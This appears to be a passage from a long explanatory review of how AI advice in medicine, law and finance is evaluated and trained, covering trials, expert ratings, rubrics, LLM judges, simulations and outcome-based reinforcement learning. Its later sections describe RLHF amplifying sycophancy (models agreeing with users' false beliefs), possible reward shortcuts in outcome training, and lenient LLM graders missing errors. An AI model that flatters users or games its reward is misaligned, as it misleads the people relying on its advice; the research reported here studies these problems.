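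People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who had not. The advice may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to follow it, and someone whose life is already improving may find it easier to act. The hobby group had the same pattern. Without that group, an evaluator could have mistaken a difference between people for a benefit of personal advice.

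The comparison group also limits the conclusion. Talking about hobbies with the same chatbot controls for the pleasure of a friendly conversation, so the trial can isolate what discussing a personal problem adds. But the hobby group received advice too, and every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people with a problem would have been better off talking to a friend, seeing a professional or doing nothing. The paper's full title says that following AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is a broader claim than the comparison supports.

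A single conversation and a follow-up within three weeks are also a weak test of career or health advice. Someone who starts retraining may feel more stressed for months before finding a better job, and a person who sees a doctor about a symptom may avoid a serious illness without feeling any different. Regular users may also have many conversations with a chatbot that remembers earlier ones. The trial did test limited personalisation by giving GPT-4o some participants' background details and questionnaire answers. This raised the share who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

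The participants were also safer than ordinary users of GPT-4o, because a second model checked every reply and blocked those that seemed harmful. After reviewing the blocked replies, the researchers estimated that without this filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial found no lasting harm among members of the general public who used a filtered chatbot once, which is weak evidence about people in a crisis who use a chatbot every day.

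### How far the results apply to newer models

Both trials used GPT-4o, and by late 2026 many patients and clinicians were using more capable models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time. A newer model might identify dangerous symptoms that GPT-4o missed, or give advice that more officers were willing to follow. It might also make rarer but more persuasive mistakes. Neither trial can show which of these would happen.

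With any model, clinic patients would still often recover without help, and even perfect advice could prevent only the failures that a better decision at the clinic would have avoided. If a newer model halved the failure rate, a trial the size of the Kenyan one would have a good chance of detecting the change, but a reduction of a tenth would probably go undetected again.

The Kenyan data could still help test a newer model. The researchers plan to release the notes, GPT-4o's advice and the patients' outcomes for the 2,000 visits that physicians reviewed. An evaluator could run the newer model on the same notes and count how often its advice would lead to a different treatment. If it rarely did, the evaluator would have little reason to expect a different result from a new trial. If it often did, the old outcomes could not show whether the new advice was better, because no patient in the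 trial received it.

The finding that people readily act on a chatbot's personal advice may apply more widely than the finding about well-being, because it depends partly on users' habits and trust. But newer chatbots may give different advice, and people may trust them more or less than they trusted GPT-4o in July 2025. To claim that a newer model improves users' lives, a developer would need a new trial, preferably with a group that doesn't use a chatbot and a follow-up long enough for the advice to take effect.

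## Judging advice when no outcome can be observed

Trials like the Kenyan one need thousands of patients, and for much professional advice nobody will ever run a trial. Developers still have to choose which system to release, and clinics and law firms have to choose which to buy. They rely on substitutes for outcomes: experts' opinions, rubrics, other AI models, simulations, and checks on whether a system contradicts itself.

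### Asking experts

The simplest substitute for an observed outcome is a panel of professionals who rate the advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Physicians rated each answer, without knowing its source, on a five-point scale in 11 areas, including accuracy, safety and communication.

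Such ratings measure how closely an answer matches what the raters believe. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that panels of raters generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Many researchers made up their own rating criteria, which makes it hard to compare results across studies.

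Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 evaluations nominally about treatment, drawn from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. A language model used each study's title and abstract to classify what the study had treated as ground truth, and the researchers checked the classifications. Of the 789 evaluations, 702 (89%) relied on guidelines (303) or human opinion (399). Only 51 used the real outcomes of treatment, and four of those took the outcomes from randomised trials.

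These counts are approximate, because an abstract may not mention every source of ground truth. Kaul and Khurshid also judged that 211 of the 789 studies did not really focus on treatment. But the gap between 702 and 51 is too wide for such errors to explain.

### A drug that worked outside its label

Kaul and Khurshid's examples include a 28-year-old woman who was hospitalized nine times in a year with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Her doctors found a variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis and tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The pancreatitis resolved completely. Kaul and Khurshid turned the published case into a multiple-choice question about how useful ivacaftor would be for her, and the correct answer was "effective, with low certainty".

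Two recent benchmarks use official drug labels to write and check such questions. In one of them, a language model reads the label and checks whether the proposed answer is right and the alternatives are wrong. Kaul and Khurshid proposed a wrong answer, "ineffective", and Google's Gemini approved it in both checks. A drug label covers only the uses regulators have approved, but doctors often prescribe drugs for other uses. If the question had entered the benchmark with that answer, a system that answered correctly would have lost a mark.

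Gemini could reason about the case when it had better evidence. It chose the correct answer when given the published case report, and it still rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from heavy drinking. The error therefore came from using the label as ground truth.

One woman's recovery is limited evidence that a drug works, since she might have improved without it, but a missing entry on its label is no evidence that the drug would fail. Pharmacists review the questions in one of the two benchmarks and might have caught the mistake.

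### What expert judgment can do

For some qualities, such as empathy, an expert's or a patient's opinion is the best evidence there could be.

Experts can also detect differences that would be hard to see in rare outcomes. They can judge the process of care, such as the choice of drug, at every visit, whether or not the patient later falls ill. In the Kenyan trial, ratings of 2,000 visits showed a clear improvement, but the outcomes of more than 9,000 patients did not. Suppose a tool reduces treatment errors from 55% of visits to 48%. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting that reduction would take about 800 visits per group. Detecting the same proportional fall in a 2% failure rate would take about 44,500 patients per group.

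The smaller study is useful only if fewer errors lead to better health. That link is strongest where trials have established it. If randomised trials have shown that a drug saves lives after a heart attack, an evaluator relies on real outcomes, though from other patients, when checking that an AI system recommends the drug. Many guidelines rest on such trials, so at least some of Kaul and Khurshid's 303 guideline-based evaluations are tied to outcomes.

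Guidelines are less reliable for unusual patients. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman whose swollen feet were a side effect of one of her heart drugs. Her physician replaced that drug and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions, followed the heart failure guidelines and suggested increasing the diuretic. An evaluator who scored both plans against the guidelines could have preferred OpenEvidence's plan, even though it was worse.

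### Two panels with opposite results

Expert panels can also disagree about which system is better, even when the raters don't know which system wrote each answer. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* comparison, summarised in CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, twelve clinicians rated answers to 100 real queries. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on these ratings and on every other test in the study. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with older models, reached the same conclusion.

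*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports the opposite. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. OpenEvidence ranked first on every measure, although two of the general models were newer than those in the *Nature Medicine* study. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Of the 807 questions, 620 were queries that had been submitted to OpenEvidence by physicians, and physicians may tend to ask it questions it answers well.

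Low agreement between raters would not necessarily explain such a reversal. The *Nature Medicine* clinicians made 1,800 ratings, or about three per answer if all six systems in the study answered every query. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores, the reliability of the average of k raters is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the correlation between raters is 0.2, a single rating is unreliable, but the average of three has a reliability of 0.43. Averaging over 100 queries makes the comparison between systems more stable. However, averaging reduces only the errors that raters make independently. If most raters prefer long answers with many references, adding more raters will not remove that bias.

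### How experts build rubrics

A rubric replaces a rater's overall impression with a list of yes-or-no criteria. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for grading answers in 5,000 health conversations. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for law and finance.

For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work and on what clients ask them. They also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10 based on its importance. Another expert reviewed and edited the work, and software checked that each criterion was clear and self-contained. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not, and agreement was 93.9%.

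Here is how a short rubric might grade advice to the client who was offered $80,000 to settle her $200,000 claim.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the $30,000 cost of a trial from the expected award | 9 | Yes |
| Warns that she would be $30,000 out of pocket if she lost | 6 | No |
| Explains how a higher chance of winning would change the advice | 5 | Yes |
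| Promises that she would win | −10 | No |

The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive weights, or 14/20 = 0.70. None of these criteria tests whether her chance of winning is really 50%, although the advice depends on that figure. A rubric can show that an adviser reasoned in the approved way from a forecast without showing that the forecast was accurate.

Rubrics may also reflect what experts can look up more than what they have learned from practice. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for questions from clinicians, and traced about 86% of its clinical criteria to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies estimate that the care doctors give follows guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and some departures from guidelines are mistakes. But a doctor who sensibly departs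 from a guideline for a particular patient may still write the guideline's answer into a rubric.

### How well graders agree

Someone must then decide whether each answer meets each criterion. Researchers often measure agreement between two graders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 80% of answers. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 87% of the time, κ is 0.19/0.32, or about 0.59.

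On 101 PRBench tasks, the average κ between two experts was 0.589. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was similar, at 0.605, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was lower, at 0.535. The experts agreed far more about which criteria were valid than about whether an answer met them.

A language model can match this level of agreement without being accurate. GPT-4.1 also grades HealthBench, and OpenAI reported that the model agrees with clinicians as well as they agree with one another. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 examples in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

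| | Both clinicians found no error | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 found no error | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 found an error | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66%. In the others, at least one was wrong, and the labels can't show which. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all of those cases, its accuracy was 66% and the clinicians' was about 88%. If it was always right, the clinicians' accuracy was about 79%.

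The same counts suggest that GPT-4.1 was lenient. When one clinician found an error, the other did so 42% of the time, but GPT-4.1 did so only 29%. Even when both clinicians found an error, GPT-4.1 approved the answer in 246 of 451 cases. A single figure for agreement hides this because clinicians found no error in most answers. For medical advice, missing an error can matter much more than raising a false alarm, so an evaluator should report missed errors and false alarms separately.

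### Language models as judges

*ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested LLM judges on investment reasoning, where real returns arrive late and depend heavily on luck. Four models received an hour of cryptocurrency prices, a portfolio and a set of trading limits, then made trades and explained them. Three LLM judges scored 1,000 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

The judges agreed well overall, with a weighted κ of 0.72, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But κ was only 0.20 on one vaguely worded criterion, whether the explanation took account of the trading limits. When Chang and colleagues rewrote that criterion to require explicit arithmetic and had one judge rescore a sample, a different model came first on it.

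The researchers also planted 50 long, confident explanations that were wrong and 50 short ones that were correct. Ordinary explanations scored 4.35 on average. The long, wrong ones rightly scored much lower, averaging 1.44, but the short, correct ones averaged only 1.54.

Chang and colleagues describe a penalty for explanations under about 60 words, but their other results suggest that length can't fully account for low scores. About 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations were that short, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009 points. The planted explanations were also deliberately written without hedging. Because one of the six criteria rewarded the handling of uncertainty, they were likely to lose points for this omission even if the trades were sound.

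Chang, Zhu and Chen work for a company, Blossom AI, and their task was artificial. It used an hour of cryptocurrency prices, whereas an investor might study a company's accounts and plans before buying its shares, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to real investment advice. The experiment is still a clear example of judges that agree closely with one another and make the same mistake. Before trusting a judge's scores, an evaluator can easily check for such mistakes by having the judge score answers of known quality, including short correct ones.

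### Simulated patients

Simulation is another way to test advice before anyone depends on it. A developer might have one language model play a patient and another give advice, then check what the "patient" decides to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with real people.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. Then 1,298 British adults imagined having the symptoms and decided what to do. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a comparison group used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a health website.

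| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the doctors' course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The models' own scores did not predict how well people would do with their help. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the comparison group as among people using the models, and the two groups chose the right course of action about equally often. Scores on exam questions were also a poor guide. For some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the related exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

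The simulated patients named a relevant condition more often than real people did, but their success in a given scenario did not predict real people's success in it. Real people often left out important symptoms, and their first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of all conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer.

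These models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions or clearer explanations. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results for users. The study also measured agreement with doctors, because none of the participants were actually ill. It is still good evidence that developers should test advice on the people who will use it.

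### Simulated lifetimes

Vereckey describes research in which the economist Taha Choukhmane and his colleagues simulated the lifetime results of chatbots' financial advice. Such a simulation turns the advice into a rule, such as what fraction of income to save and how much of the savings to hold in stocks at each age. A computer then applies the rule to thousands of imaginary lives, drawing wages, spells of unemployment and investment returns at random from patterns in past data. The evaluator can compare how much people could spend under the advice and under another rule.

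Simulation gets around the problem of the counterfactual outcome, because the same imaginary person can live through the same recessions twice with different advice. But the result depends on the assumptions in the economic model, which economists call a life-cycle model. These include how wages and investment returns will behave, what taxes and pensions people will face, how faithfully they will follow the advice, and how much they dislike risk.

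Suppose one retirement plan gives an income of either $60,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, and another guarantees $36,000. Someone who cares only about the average will prefer the risky plan, which averages $40,000. A common alternative assumption is that doubling a person's income adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. On that assumption, the risky plan is worth as much as a guaranteed income of √(60,000 × 20,000), or about $34,600, so the safe plan is better.

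An evaluator should therefore repeat the simulation with different assumptions and see whether the ranking changes. If one chatbot's advice does better under every plausible assumption about risk and returns, its advantage is fairly convincing. The simulation will still miss anything the model leaves out, such as a client who panics and sells everything in a crash.

### Checking for contradictions

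Two people in Bean and colleagues' study described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Even an evaluator with no medical knowledge could tell that at least one answer was wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They looked for contradictions in chess analysis, forecasts and legal decisions. In one case, a language model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his record.

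Probabilities are especially easy to check because they have to obey fixed rules. If exactly one side must win a lawsuit, the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. The chance that a case will end by June can't be higher than the chance that it will end by December. The chance of winning both the trial and an appeal can't be higher than the chance of winning the trial.

Suppose an AI adviser tells the plaintiff's lawyer that the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, and tells the defendant's lawyer that the defendant has a 55% chance. The total is 115%, so at least one forecast must be too high by at least 7.5 percentage points. Paleka and others later measured such contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. If each forecast were the price of a contract that pays $1 if that side wins, a trader could sell both contracts for $1.15, pay out $1, and keep 15 cents whoever won.

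Paleka and his co-authors found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Contradictions are therefore a useful early warning of inaccurate forecasts, but their absence doesn't establish accuracy. An adviser who gives every plaintiff a 90% chance of winning and every defendant 10% is consistent, even if half of the plaintiffs lose. Developers could also remove contradictions without making the forecasts better informed, for example by rescaling a plaintiff's 60% chance and the defendant's 55% to 52% and 48% so that they add up to 100%.

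Evaluators can also check recommendations for consistency. An adviser who tells a client to accept a $70,000 settlement but refuse $80,000 on the same facts has made a mistake, whatever a jury would have decided. Advice should also stay the same when the evaluator changes an irrelevant detail, such as the client's name or the order of the facts.

### Testing a substitute where outcomes exist

An evaluator who has outcomes for only some cases can use them to test and correct the substitute. Suppose an AI adviser tells 1,000 people whether their insurer will pay a claim they have already filed. An LLM judge approves 80% of the answers. The evaluator then chooses 200 of these people at random and finds out what their insurers decided. The judge had approved 82% of those 200 answers, but only 70% were right. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 is

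80% + (70% − 82%) = 68%

The judge's value depends on how often it is wrong about individual cases. If it was wrong in 44 of the 200 cases, the 95% margin of error on the corrected estimate is about 6 points, which is no better than using the 200 outcomes alone. If it was wrong in only 24, the fewest possible with these figures, the margin is about 4 points, and the judge is worth using.

The 200 cases must be a random sample. If the evaluator heard only from people who complained, most of the known answers would be wrong ones, and the correction would be too large.

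A substitute measure is harder to test for recommendations, because no single outcome shows that a recommendation was right. The evaluator needs trials that randomly assign people to different advisers, to see whether advisers with better ratings also produce better results. One or two trials aren't enough, because a worthless rating can match the results by chance. With three advisers, it has a one in six chance of putting them in the correct order. As with surrogate outcomes, a rating that works for one kind of advice may fail for another.

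Kaul and Khurshid suggest testing AI systems against completed randomised trials. The system would predict a treatment's effect, and the evaluator would compare the prediction with the trial's result. This tests knowledge of treatments against real outcomes without exposing any patient to the system's advice. But the system must not have seen the result, and a trial's average effect may not apply to a particular patient.

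Cases with observed outcomes may also differ from cases without them. A law firm can test an LLM judge against verdicts, but the cases that reach trial tend to be close. The firm could compare the LLM judge's error rate in trials that followed serious settlement talks with its error rate in other trials. If the rates are very different, the firm should not assume that a correction based on verdicts will work for clients who settled.

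## Training AI systems on outcomes

Evaluators use outcome labels to measure how good a system's forecasts are. Developers can use the same labels to improve the forecasts by rewarding the system when it gives a high probability to what happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with a language model that reads the news.

Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each question goes through five steps.

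1. Freeze the information at a chosen date. The model gets only articles published by then, with a yes/no question about a later event.
2. Have the model reason about the question and state a probability four separate times. The answers vary because a language model generates text partly at random.
3. Use later articles to find out whether the event occurred.
4. Give each forecast its log score.
5. Subtract the average of the four scores from each one. Adjust the model to make the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely, and the rest less likely.

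The events were already over when training began, so the researchers did not have to wait for the outcomes.

Suppose the four forecasts are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The table gives each one's log score minus the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event occurs | If it does not | Average over many such questions, if the event occurs in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.55 | +0.54 | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
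| 60% | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.43 | −0.72 | −0.03 |

On any single question, the most extreme forecast on the correct side gets the largest reward. Over many similar questions, a forecast of 60% does best, because the log score is a proper scoring rule. Subtracting the average also removes some of the effect of luck. An event that nobody could have foreseen lowers all four scores, but the least wrong of the four forecasts still gets the largest reward.

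### What the training achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 questions from Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.218 to 0.104. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the original model was barely better than that. Taking the median of seven answers from the original model lowered its Brier score only slightly, to 0.239. A version of Qwen3 about seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training.

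The researchers did not compare these scores with the base rate. If 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, a forecaster who said 23% every time would have scored 0.177, slightly better than the trained model. The model was a weak forecaster before training and clearly improved, but it may still not be a strong one.

The questions covered events days to several weeks ahead. The researchers used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine the outcomes of the training questions, and discarded any that it could not resolve with high confidence. The training therefore covered mostly clear-cut events. All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers software for producing such training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the model and the data, so others can check the result.

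There is also a small risk of leakage. *Future-as-Label* says that every training event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, point out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date, and its developers released it only in April 2025. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, so the model could have learned some of the answers. Its poor score before training on outcomes suggests that it had not learned many of them.

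In a follow-up, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) worked with the academic forecasting researchers Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock. They trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five different proper scoring rules and tested it on 965 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. Training with the log score cut the ECE from 0.110 to 0.043, but raised the AUROC only from 0.725 to 0.741. The model therefore improved mainly by stating more accurate probabilities, and became only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

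The results depended on the scoring rule, even though all five rules reward honesty. A rule that gives most weight to errors near 50% reduced the ECE only to 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

### Rewarding the answer or the probability

Yes/no questions are a noisy way to teach reasoning, because a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of being right. Chandak and colleagues therefore used open-ended questions, such as "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" Language models wrote these questions from about 248,000 news articles and then filtered them, leaving a training set of 52,183 questions called OpenForesight.

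More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer before editing, and training without removing such clues made the model worse at forecasting.

The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues tried three rewards. The simplest gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. This damaged calibration so badly that the model would have scored better by stating zero confidence every time.

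The second reward was a version of the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model is right to be q confident, its expected reward is

q × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − q) × q² = q²

A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.01 on average, and answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. Because such guesses added so little reward, the model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

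Adding the two rewards raises the expected value of the 10% guess to 0.11. The model still does best by stating its true confidence, because the extra point for a correct answer doesn't depend on the confidence it states. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made more correct predictions. The final model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a language model), but it had a better Brier score on 302 later questions than GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion.

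*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports that rewarding only correct answers makes language models more overconfident in mathematics, where the labels are almost perfect. Good outcome labels are therefore not enough to produce good calibration. The reward also has to depend on the probability the model states.

### Hospital notes, company filings and court judgments

Lightning Rod Labs has applied its method to professional records. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) split the notes from each of 702 hospital admissions at a random time before discharge. They used Gemini to write questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and to answer them from the later ones.

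*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the risks that American companies must describe in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Gemini turned these risks into questions and looked for the answers in the same companies' later filings. Some questions covered nearly eight months.

The table compares the company's four studies. The last column is the Brier score for giving every question the same base-rate probability.

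| Test questions | Brier score before and after training | ECE before and after | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | Not reported |
| News, 7 to 90 days (log-score training) | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 | 0.204 |
| Hospital notes | 0.199 → 0.145 | 0.127 → 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Company filings | 0.238 → 0.198 | 0.142 → 0.029 | 0.224 |

The starting models were no better than the base rate on the hospital questions and worse than it on the filings. After training, both clearly beat the base rate. But OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not trained for either task, scored 0.146 on the hospital questions and 0.199 on the filings, almost the same as the trained models. A more capable model may therefore be as accurate without task-specific training, though the model trained on filings was better calibrated than GPT-5.

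The hospital labels also limit what the model could learn. Whether a patient receives dialysis is mainly a doctor's decision. A model could predict these decisions perfectly without learning whether dialysis helps, which it would need to know to recommend treatment. Questions about whether the patient would die are closer to what a patient cares about. The 500 test questions came from only about 50 admissions at one hospital, so they provide less evidence than questions about 500 unrelated cases would.

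For the filings, the label records what a company disclosed, which may differ from what happened. The 41 test questions about legal and regulatory events had the lowest Brier score, at 0.109. That may only mean few of them resolved yes, since rare events produce low Brier scores even when the forecaster has no skill. Training didn't improve the forecasts about revenue and sales.

Training on a final outcome can also encourage shortcuts. A model that generates a patient's future record event by event could be rewarded for skipping straight to the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) checked for this by comparing the generated records with real ones. The generated events became more realistic after training, and the models were not simply skipping the events in between.

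In criminal law, *JPO* (2026) rewards a model for matching the court's charges, sentence and choice of statutory articles. The reward for articles is the share of the model's articles that the court applied, multiplied by the share of the court's articles that the model named. If the court applied three articles and the model correctly named two of them and no others, the reward is 1 × 2/3, or about 0.67. Listing every possible article doesn't help the model, because each one the court did not apply lowers the first share. A judgment records what the court decided, which may be wrong, so a model trained to match judgments will also learn to repeat any mistakes that courts make regularly.

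### What happens when the reward is approval

For most advice, developers have no outcomes to train on, so they use people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A client comparing two answers about a settlement doesn't yet know how the case will end, so she can only pick the one that seems better at the time, perhaps because it sounds confident or agrees with her.

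By 2024, researchers had evidence of bias towards both agreement and confidence. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and others, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Agreeing with users at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) cites work by Leng and others in which models that predict people's choices gave confident answers higher scores. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

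More recent work explains how training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that sycophancy increases when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In a simplified version of their model, suppose that raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief 60% of the time. Training then changes the odds of agreeing (agreements divided by corrections) to

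new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^β

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. If the model originally agreed with 30% of false beliefs, it would agree with 39% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 5. The raters' preference is the same in both cases. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would still agree only 7% of the time with the stronger training, so a model that is sure of its facts is much safer.

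In the researchers' experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every setting tested. The researchers also derive a penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. To measure sycophancy, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false, which is harder to establish for a legal forecast than for a question of fact.

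Training on approval can also harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and worse calibrated afterwards, even when they become more accurate. Its evidence includes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a model released in 2023. The paper also reports that later models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a cause of their miscalibration and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining.

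The link between sycophancy and poor calibration is less certain. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a small model for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. The model's expected calibration error on 1,000 exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, but chance could easily explain a difference that small, so the title overstates the evidence. Despite the training, the model often corrected the wrong answers, and the exam questions didn't include a user's opinion for it to agree with. A longer experiment might find a larger effect.

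Calibration also depends on the task. GPT-5's ECE was 0.042 on the hospital questions and 0.081 on the company filings, so a general-purpose commercial model can state fairly accurate probabilities when asked for a number. The same model might sound much more certain in an ordinary conversation, where it isn't asked for a probability.

### Learning only from approved cases

A system that learns from its own decisions can make a mistake that it never corrects. Suppose a lender makes money on any group of borrowers in which fewer than 10% default. Only 5% of freelancers would default, but the lender doesn't know that. It lends to five freelancers, and one of them defaults. The lender's system now estimates a default rate of 20%, rejects all other freelancers, and never gets the data that would correct its estimate. With a true rate of 5%, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the first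 five loans will default.

A lender that makes the opposite mistake, lending to a group it should refuse, will correct it because it sees whether those borrowers repay. If 20% of another group would default, the first five borrowers might all repay, and the lender would continue lending to the group until it saw the defaults. Over time, a system that learns only from approved cases will correct most of its wrong approvals but not its wrong refusals.

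The same is true of other choices between actions. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message sent to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, nobody learns which one would have been.

The lender can avoid the trap by approving some applicants who look like bad risks. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, worked out how much of this exploration is worthwhile. When the lender can't tell applicants apart, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as the lender sees more outcomes. For example, the lender might keep lending to freelancers after five loans if their estimated default rate is below 25%, but require a rate below 12% after 200 loans. The threshold starts out looser because an early loan can improve decisions about every later applicant, while the two-hundredth adds little information.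 If applicants fall into a limited number of types, the lender should apply a separate threshold to each type.

This policy costs less than approving a fixed share of refused applicants forever, but it costs more when outcomes take longer to learn. If it takes two years to learn whether a borrower will default, the lender has to lend leniently for two years before it can tighten its threshold.

Exploration would be unacceptable in some fields, such as child protection. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose relying on experts where they nearly always agree. The researchers studied calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the researchers wanted to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home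 within two years. They knew that outcome only for the reports that workers had chosen to investigate.

The researchers first train a model to predict the workers' decisions. If a report's predicted chance of being investigated is below 5%, the researchers label it as a case in which no removal would occur, assuming that the workers are right to dismiss it. They then train the final model on these cases and the ones with real outcomes.

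With the county's real records, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few reports that workers dismissed so consistently. The method helped much more in a simulation that assumed the workers' confident dismissals were always correct. There, a model trained only on investigated cases overestimated the risk of many dismissed cases. Because of that assumption, the simulation can't show whether real workers' confident dismissals are correct.

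This assumption is the method's main danger. If every loan officer refuses applicants from one neighbourhood out of prejudice, the method will label all those applicants as defaulters. The system will learn the prejudice and seem more trustworthy to the officers because its predictions match their judgments. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because of shared misconceptions or biases, and leave that problem for future work. They also suggest using the method as a check. If the predictions of a model trained on outcomes conflict with the experts' judgments about cases they nearly always refuse, at least one of the two is wrong, and an evaluator should find out which.

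### From fast public questions to slow professional ones

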